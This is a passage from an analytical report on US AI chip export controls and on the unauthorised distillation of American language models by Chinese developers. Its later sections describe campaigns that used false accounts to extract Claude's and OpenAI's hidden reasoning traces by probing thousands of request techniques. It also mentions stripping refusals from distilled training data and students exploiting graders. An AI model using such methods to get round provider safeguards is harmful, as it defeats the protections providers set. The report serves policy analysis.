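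The known prosecutions involve much smaller quantities. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists several. In February 2025, police in Singapore arrested nine people and prosecutors charged three. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in Los Angeles with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips through a front company. In 2026, they indicted three men linked to Super Micro, a large American server maker, including an executive. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China.

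Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive but has since returned.

Most chips pass through several companies before they reach a data centre, which makes it difficult to hold anyone responsible. A few large distributors sell to a wide network of smaller resellers. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they have "knowledge" of the diversion. Avellar and Grunewald explain that knowledge does not require certainty, and that an exporter must ask questions when it sees suspicious signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is liable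 too, but American authorities may need another government's help to see its records or arrest its staff.

### Checking where chips are

The House committee wants Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Avellar and Grunewald review methods that could be ready in about a year:

| Method | What it checks | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
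|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | The paper trail from manufacturer to data centre | Low | Forged papers and hidden ownership |
| On-site inspection | The chips and serial numbers in a building | High | Cost, staff time and staged equipment |
| Remote video inspection | The same, by camera | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Response delay | A chip's distance from servers in known places | High | Little information while chips are in transit or storage |
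| Customer checks | Who owns and controls the buyer | Medium | They take place before export and do not monitor later use |
| Audits of cloud capacity | How much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer | Medium | Auditors need access to the company's records |

The response-delay method uses the limited speed of signals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each exchange covers the distance twice. This gives a limit on how far away the chip can be:

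d ≤ 100 × t

Here d is the distance in kilometres and t is the time in milliseconds from sending a request to receiving the reply. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. An operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

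Avellar and Grunewald suggest using location verification as a cheap first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, which has a small budget and outdated technology. Even a method that smugglers can sometimes defeat makes their business riskier and more expensive. But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it, so a server in Malaysia rented to a customer in Beijing would pass the check.

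### Renting chips abroad

When Nvidia ships a server to a Malaysian company, the export ends at the Malaysian data centre. If that company rents the server to a Chinese developer, no hardware moves. Export rules written for shipments therefore did not cover such rentals, as long as the chips had reached Malaysia legally.

The rules were stricter if a Chinese company wanted to own the server. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent. A Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed American permission to buy a server, but could rent the same server from a local company without it. A legal commentary, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), notes that the licence requirement predates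 the abandoned 2025 framework.

Some of these rentals were large. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. The hardware cost more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times as much as all the equipment Aolani reportedly had before. The chips' combined 8-bit performance equals that of roughly 80,000 H100s, about the same as Huawei's entire campus in Inner Mongolia. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, reportedly trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia.

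Nvidia began to restrict such rentals before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia required its cloud partners to keep 51 percent of their business non-Chinese. By then the black-market price of a rack of B300s had risen to $2.8 million.

### The November 2026 rule

A new BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The government still cannot require a licence for the rental itself, so the rule controls the hardware according to how a data centre will use it. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.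 "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

The rule applies regardless of the nationality of the data centre's owner. It also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has, such as by switching them from local customers to Chinese ones. Linked data centres count as one if their operator networks them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could stay below the limit by spreading one large cluster over several buildings.

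The rule adds a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement applies whoever the final customer is, but companies with American headquarters are exempt from it if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Recommendation systems, which choose the products and posts that people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt from the remote access rule.

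Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for a company that plans to buy another generation of Nvidia chips, but less so for one that could keep using the chips it has. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals contestable. The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking public comments until 19 January.

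The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes authorship of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to BIS. The rule came less than a year after BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, so Washington now lets some Chinese companies own older American chips at home but makes it harder for them to rent newer ones abroad.

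### What fits below the threshold

An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so about 758 of them reach the limit of 12,000,000. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. A B300 performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, so about 222 are enough to reach the limit. The chips run slightly faster in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, at about 60,000 TPP each, so two racks stay under the limit and three exceed it.

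DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. On 758 chips, that would take about 3,680 hours, or five months. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power in one foreign data centre to repeat V3's final training run without triggering the new requirement. V3 drew worldwide attention two years ago. To stay under the limit, the operator could not serve any other Chinese customer during those five months, because the limit applies to all of them together.

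Five months is slow in a field that changes this quickly, and a run that needed ten times the computing power of V3 would be impractical because it would take more than four years. The developer could rent from several data centres, but if it linked them for a single training run, they might count as one. Separate sites are more useful for work that divides easily, such as small experiments or serving customers.

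The threshold therefore blocks frontier training runs on rented computing power much more effectively than it blocks research or the training of models that need less computing power. As training becomes more efficient, developers will also be able to train more capable models without crossing the threshold, unless BIS lowers it.

### Early effects

Sellers soon began offering thousands of B300s. Many of these chips were meant for data centres with Chinese customers, according to a CNBC report cited in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, blamed the new rule. Rental prices dipped, and Asian data centres tried to rent spare capacity to American buyers. Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales,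 2026).

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, by SemiAnalysis's count. These reports cover little more than two weeks, and some companies may be waiting to see how BIS handles the first applications.

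In June, Brookings warned against extending controls to third countries, because it would isolate American companies from the world market while achieving little. It cited the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks Chinese developers can meet their needs with domestic chips, and it called the reported scale of offshore access marginal. The market's reaction to the rule suggests that Chinese demand was more than marginal, since its loss led sellers to look for new buyers for thousands of Nvidia's best chips. The warning about American companies is harder to dismiss. The rule makes Nvidia's products more difficult to buy in five countries that are building data centres for many customers besides China, and Huawei would like to sell there once it has chips to spare.

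The rule may also make smuggling more attractive. Chinese developers who lose access to rented chips still want computing power, and some data centres in the region now own hardware they cannot easily use. Transfers within the five countries also need a licence unless the buyer is American, and this requirement should limit resale if BIS can enforce it. A South China Morning Post reporter found B300 servers still on offer in Shenzhen after the rule took effect. One vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

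### Renting chips and selling answers

Chip rental is commercially a service, since the customer pays by the hour and never takes possession of the chips. But for a developer in Beijing, it serves much the same purpose as buying them. The tenant chooses the program, supplies the data and keeps the trained weights, without having to show the operator what they are for. The case for treating large rentals as exports rests on this similarity.

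Existing law makes that difficult, and the November rule avoids the problem by controlling the chips according to their later use. The rule has less effect on chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, now waiting in the Senate, would let BIS regulate remote use directly. In November, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought this bill or a similar one was likely to move forward, but warned that badly designed restrictions would damage American interests.

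The House committee would go further and also treat access to a model's capabilities as equivalent to an export. It regards API access as the same loophole, applied to models rather than chips. Earlier rules for one class of approved foreign data centres, as they stood in August 2026 and as reproduced by CustomsMobile, permitted both API access and the rental of chips for inference. They were more lenient about running a finished model than about training a new one.

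An API customer has much less control than a company that rents chips. The American developer chooses the model, keeps the weights and can inspect or refuse each request. But the customer benefits from training that the developer has already paid for, and generating the answers takes very little computing power. Suppose a customer collects a billion tokens of answers from a model with 100 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations, which a single chip performing 300 trillion operations a second can complete in about eight days.

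A threshold of 758 chips would never apply to such a customer. Officials can limit rented computing power by counting chips and hours, because a tenant has to rent more of them to train a larger model. The value of a model's answers depends on their content and on how the customer uses them.

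## How a model's behaviour is copied, and what that saves

An AI model's answers are valuable to rival developers mainly because they can serve as training data. In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into small, cheap ones. Unauthorised distillation uses the same technique, but it breaks the teacher model's terms of use and often relies on false accounts or resellers.

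### What counts as distillation

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, which works at once and behaves exactly like the original. Distillation produces a different model (the student) that resembles the original (the teacher), at least on questions similar to those in the student's training data. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), the student gets pairs of prompts and responses, but none of the teacher's weights, internal calculations or training data. The student can therefore have a different size and design. This can work because a model's knowledge, as *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes it, is a mapping from inputs to outputs, which another network can learn with entirely different parameters.

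A developer can also use a rival's model as a tool, for example to write the software that runs its own training. This may save a lot of time, but it isn't distillation because the developer's model never trains on the rival model's answers. The boundary is less clear when the rival's model rewrites or cleans up training data. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, Nathan Lambert counts such work as distillation and considers most of it benign.

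Text written by AI models is also common on the internet, so any student trained on a large collection of web pages will take in some of it. This happens without the student's developer opening an account with the teacher's owner or choosing the questions, and the owner has no practical way to stop it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doubts that a company trying to remove all reasoning traces from its training data could find them all. A developer that deliberately collects a particular model's published answers and trains on them is distilling that model, even though it doesn't use the API.

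### Learning from probabilities

Hinton and colleagues worked with networks that sort inputs into classes, such as pictures into types of object. The network calculates a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher model scores a picture of a car 10 for "car", 5 for "lorry" and 1 for "carrot". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3 percent, 0.7 percent and 0.01 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are 65, 24 and 11 percent. The higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn that this car looks more like a lorry than a carrot, which it could not learn from the correct label "car" alone.

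The student trains to minimise a weighted average of two errors:

L = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + w × (−log s)

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class i at the high temperature, and s is the student's probability for the correct class at temperature 1. The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second part rewards the correct answer, and Hinton and colleagues got the best results when its weight w was small. The factor T² compensates for the high temperature, which weakens the corrections from the first part.

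"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. In another test, the smaller network's training data contained no 3s. After an adjustment to its general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

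### Learning from text

Each time a language model writes a token, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A student model could in principle learn from all of these probabilities. But *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that the usual methods need the teacher's full probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share. Closed models offer neither, and their customers receive only the text.

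They therefore treat the teacher's answers as ordinary training text. According to *SODA* (2026), this is the standard method for copying closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. For each answer, the student minimises:

L = −Σ_t log q(x_t | prompt, x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token the teacher generated at position t, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. Training adjusts the student's weights until the student assigns high probability to the teacher's answers.

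Suppose a teacher would continue a sentence with "car" 70 percent of the time and "vehicle" 30 percent of the time. One answer shows only one of these words, but over many answers the average loss approaches what it would be if the student were trained directly on the teacher's probabilities. Text therefore gives the student much the same information with more noise, and the customer has to buy more tokens to compensate. Very unlikely continuations may never appear.

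Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls it inaccurate to describe training on text as "distillation", because the 2015 method used probabilities. But *KDFP* (2026) traces the idea to a 2006 paper in which student models trained on synthetic data from their teacher models, so the looser usage has some precedent.

Withholding the probabilities makes some things harder to copy. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teacher models on the questions of several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), then trained student models on unrelated outputs from those teachers. Every student improved on a graduate-level science test, even when it saw only sequences of numbers. But a hidden tendency to refuse certain requests passed weakly through text and much more strongly through probabilities.

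### From prompts to a trained student

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, ran more than 100 experiments to test each step of the process for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. In a typical experiment, they collected 10,000 records of a teacher model at work, fine-tuned a student model with 8 billion parameters on them, and measured how well the student could fix software bugs and use a command line. Each round of fine-tuning took only 160 chip-hours.

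The developer first chooses prompts. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks and found that the choice of source made a larger difference than the choices at any other step. On a sample of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the best source led to a score of 32 percent and the worst to zero. Artificial bug reports helped most with software, while questions posted on technical forums helped most with the command line. A mixture of the best four sources gave more balanced results than the best source alone.

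Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers. Reasoning traces are especially useful because they contain the intermediate steps, though companies such as OpenAI and Google now hide them. Because the teacher can fail at a task, developers often ask for several attempts. *RepoEviAgent* (2026) had GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, try each task four times, with up to 250 turns per attempt.

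The developer then filters the answers. In *RepoEviAgent*, Claude Opus 4.6 checked every attempt against a list of requirements, and only attempts that met all the essential requirements became training data. For some tasks, a simple program can check the answers, for instance by running a piece of code. Raoof and colleagues got their best results by discarding records with fewer than five turns. The advantage remained when they trained each student model on the same number of tokens, so it didn't come simply from longer training.

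Finally, the developer fine-tunes a pretrained student, which means training it a little further on the collected text, and may repeat the same examples two or three times. All of this is cheap by the standards of AI companies. *SERA* (2026) puts the cost of one record from Claude Sonnet 3.7, including an artificial bug report, at about $0.52, so 100,000 records would cost about $52,000.

### Using a teacher as a grader

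A teacher can also grade answers that the student writes itself. This happens during reinforcement learning, in which the student tries to answer a question, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in this way. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek compared every score with the rest of the group:

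A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and A_i determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an A_i of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

A program can score a mathematics answer by comparing it with a known solution, but it cannot easily score an essay. DeepSeek used its own V3 model to judge answers that were hard to score this way. It showed V3 two answers to the same question, asked four times which was better, and varied the order in case V3 favoured whichever came first. It kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer clearly won, and trained a separate grading model on them. A company could do the same with a rival's model as the judge, and would no longer need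 the rival's API once it had its own grader. It could also ask the rival's model for comments. In *EvoOPD* (2026), a closed teacher model reads the student model's answer, identifies the mistakes and suggests corrections.

Grading gives the student more freedom than imitation, since the student can score well with an answer that the teacher would never have written. The student can also learn to exploit the grader. In one of DeepSeek's experiments, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming. DeepSeek therefore used this kind of score only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round.

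In reinforcement learning, the student model also has to generate all of its own answers, usually many for each question. Interconnects notes that this step takes most of the compute and that another model's text cannot replace it. An API can supply the grades, but the developer needs its own chips for the rest of the training.

### What students learn

After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, several groups claimed that small open-weight models could nearly match it if trained on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data. They took much of the data from conversations that users had posted online, without using OpenAI's API. About 70 crowd workers rated roughly 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better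 than ChatGPT's.

The results on factual tests were very different. On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did so 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent, but many of their confident answers were wrong. Narrow copying worked much better. The same model scored 27 after training on about 6,000 examples that resembled the test. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build better base models (models that are pretrained but not yet fine-tuned) instead of relying on imitation.

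Two years later, DeepSeek had much more success. It fine-tuned open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series on 800,000 samples from R1, without reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that the samples contained about 4 billion tokens, some 27 times as many as the largest 2023 dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

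| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

A student with 32 billion parameters came fairly close to its teacher and easily beat a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral in which the advantage was smaller, with the distilled model averaging 60.7 and the other 58.9.

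DeepSeek's students had stronger base models than the students of 2023, far more data, and complete reasoning traces. These results do not show which change mattered most, but *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gives some evidence that the traces taught the students something new. It counted how many problems each model solved at least once when allowed up to hundreds of attempts per problem. Reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at problems its base model could already solve in some attempts, whereas a distilled model solved problems its base model could not.

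Copying has since worked for agents too. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned a student with 32 billion parameters on 100,000 records, and its average score on seven tests rose from 22.8 to 44.8. Its score rose from 6.8 to 47.8 on a test of medical tasks, but only from 28.9 to 32.4 on one programming test. Having the teacher repeat the same tasks stopped helping beyond about 30,000 records, and further progress required more varied tasks. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used more than 200,000 records, and its model scored 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified but only 36.8 percent on a harder version.

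Developers can easily overlook what a student fails to learn. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher's main score while losing other abilities that made the teacher reliable. Epoch AI thinks distilled models are more likely to do well on particular tests than in general, and says small ones are typically weak at recalling facts.

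The evidence on safety is mixed. Gudibande and colleagues found that students became less toxic because they copied ChatGPT's habit of refusing. But Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that a student may lose its teacher's safeguards. A developer that doesn't want refusals can remove them from the training data.

### Stronger teachers and better students

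The best-performing model is often not the best teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest on the tests, but its students averaged 11.9 percent, against 18.2 percent for the students of GLM-4.7, an older Chinese model. *OpenThoughts* (2025) had already found that QwQ-32B, a small model from Alibaba, taught mathematics and programming better than the stronger DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.3-Codex may have taught less well partly because its reasoning traces are hidden, but this can't explain the result for R1, whose traces are public.

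Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, suggest a more general reason. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and found that students had more trouble imitating better teachers and that, beyond a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 different teachers. Among the teachers with the most training, one the same size as the student improved its results by 4.3 percent, while one almost five times as large improved them by only 2.8 percent. Even some teachers weaker than the student helped, if the student also learned from ordinary text. Both studies used the teacher's probabilities and fairly small models, so they are only indirect evidence about copying through an API. If the results carry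 over, cutting off access to the best American models would hinder Chinese developers less than one might expect, at least for some kinds of training.

It is much harder for a student model to surpass its teacher by imitation alone. *SERA* says that the teacher's ability largely limits the student's. Directly imitating a weaker model can even make a stronger student worse, according to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

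Students can do better when they also learn from their own results. *Dr. OPD* (2026) uses the student's success on a task to decide which of the teacher's signals it should follow. In one experiment with a teacher and student of the same size, the student beat its teacher on all five tests. Raoof and colleagues found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model. Its average on three tests was 2.7 percent at the start, 3.6 percent after reinforcement learning alone, 15.1 percent after distillation alone, and 21.7 percent after both. Reinforcement learning alone helped little because, without some initial skill, the model rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from.

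In April 2026 a White House memorandum said that models built through unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model. The experiments support the memorandum's claim if a developer stops after imitation. They do not show that copying permanently limits a model's performance, because the developer can continue with its own training afterwards.

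### What copying costs and what it saves

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company collects 16 million exchanges with an American model, roughly the total that Anthropic has alleged against three Chinese developers. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long, the company has 32 billion tokens. It wants to fine-tune a student that someone has already pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb for training, both steps take 6 × N operations per token, so the student's size cancels out:

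32 billion / 15 trillion ≈ 0.2%

One pass through the copied answers therefore takes about 0.2 percent as much compute as the pretraining did. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the answers cost $480,000. This ignores the smaller charge for the prompts and any fees to resellers. Lambert thinks that 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange is more realistic, which changes the amounts but not the overall picture:

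| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of pretraining compute | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 32 billion | 0.2% | $480,000 |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 1.1% | $2.4 million |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 2.7% | $6 million |

For a student model the size of DeepSeek's V3, one training pass through the 32 billion tokens would take about 6,000 hours on an H800. That would cost $12,000 at the rent of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, and the answers would cost 40 times as much.

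A company that copies another model's behaviour is mainly paying to avoid work, including the work of making training data. Beren, whose company Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, points out that American developers pay billions of dollars to firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Copying a model that has already learned from such experts is far cheaper. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* argues that the saving matters most to independent developers, because large technology companies can use data from their other businesses.

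Copying also saves some discovery and trial runs, because the teacher's answers show which approach to a task works and the follower has fewer alternatives to try. This saving can be large, since AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI. Lambert describes distillation as a way for companies with more money than chips to turn money into compute, because the American developer's chips generate the data. But followers still have to find out which prompts, teachers and filters suit their own student. Epoch AI notes that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with relatively little compute, use much more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

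Beren thinks that people exaggerate the benefit of copying, because copied answers mostly give a model a useful start and the large improvements come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports this argument. It began with V3's base model and went straight to reinforcement learning, without any examples of reasoning to imitate, and its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. This took 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of what V3's training took. DeepSeek also repeated the experiment on a small model from August 2024. OpenAI had not yet released its first reasoning model, so the small model could not have absorbed such a model's reasoning from the web. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary version.

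Wildeford gives distillation more weight in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. He argues that copying an ability saves on development and can also give the next model a better starting point, especially as AI companies use their models for more of their own research. Beren's evidence shows that a capable developer can do without copying, but not how much time or compute copying saves.

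Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models' broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Savings on a narrow set of skills can be larger. One of Epoch AI's examples is the American open-weight model Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Since distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, Epoch AI treats that sixfold difference as an upper limit on what distillation saved.

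Even with these savings, developers still need a pretrained student. They can download an open-weight base model, as DeepSeek did for its smaller students, but they have to train a better one themselves. In principle, they could use distillation for pretraining too. Busbridge and colleagues find that this takes less compute than ordinary pretraining when a teacher already exists, as long as the student's training stays below a certain size. But their method needs the teacher's probabilities for billions of tokens, which closed models do not provide.

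Distillation saves compute on inference only if the developer accepts a smaller student, and DeepSeek's smaller students performed worse than its larger ones. A student that learns to reason may need more chips than before. On a set of mathematics problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o, which answers without a long reasoning trace, averaged 711 tokens in all. If a student learns to reason at the same length as R1, it will need about 12 times as much compute per problem as it would if it answered like GPT-4o.

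## How much Chinese models owe to American ones

The debate about distillation involves two claims. The first is that Chinese developers have collected answers from American models on a large scale without permission. The second is that these answers explain why Chinese models perform so well. Account records can support the first claim. Testing the second would require training the same models without the American answers, which only the Chinese developers could do.

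*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that China's rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models through distillation, and that people are wrong to treat this progress as proof that export controls don't work. If Anthropic is right, a strong Chinese model is poor evidence that China can do without American chips. Closing off American models would also set Chinese developers back a long way in that case, but it would achieve little if distillation explains little of Chinese models' performance.

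### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so developers there go through resellers that run large networks of false accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of getting Claude to answer more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 such accounts. It gave the number of requests for each company but not the number of accounts, except to say that Moonshot had used hundreds.

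Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek also asked Claude to answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship. MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

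A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September and covers seven Chinese companies. The numbers are much larger:

| Developer | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not included | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
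| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not included | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not included | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No total |
| SenseTime | Not included | No total |

The September figures add up to about 190 million. On an average day in July, DeepSeek sent more than five times as many requests as the February report attributed to it in total. In June, Anthropic had also reported 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June to the US Senate. That period partly overlaps with the one in the table.

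These totals do not measure how much training data the companies gained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their models' own. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but any it did not save only served customers. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and build software for reinforcement learning, which is using a rival's model as a tool rather than distilling it.

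Anthropic's attribution is fairly convincing, partly because the reports are so specific. They describe one developer that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find which ones made Claude reveal its reasoning, and then used those in a larger campaign. Some of the relayed conversations came from Chinese police contractors and a user whom Anthropic links to the Chinese military, and contained material that an American company could hardly have obtained otherwise.

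But outsiders cannot check the attribution. The September report lists the web domains and network addresses behind a dating fraud, but not those behind the distillation campaigns. Anthropic also says that its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. This research is its most direct evidence about performance, but Anthropic does not publish the size of the improvement, the student models it used or the tests it ran.

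Anthropic has a commercial interest in weakening its Chinese rivals, and it supports export controls. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded publicly or answered requests for comment. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property said that American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Unless they sue, they don't have to show their evidence to a court or to the companies they accuse.

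### Evidence from OpenAI and Reuters

OpenAI published a separate accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators tricked its models into reproducing reasoning traces that OpenAI hides from customers, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw a little activity in early July, then 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when it stopped the campaign, OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

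OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot and said it didn't know whether the rest was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic's report makes OpenAI's more credible, because Anthropic found Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar trick to recover Claude's hidden reasoning. Academic researchers also discovered the weakness and reported it to OpenAI in August.

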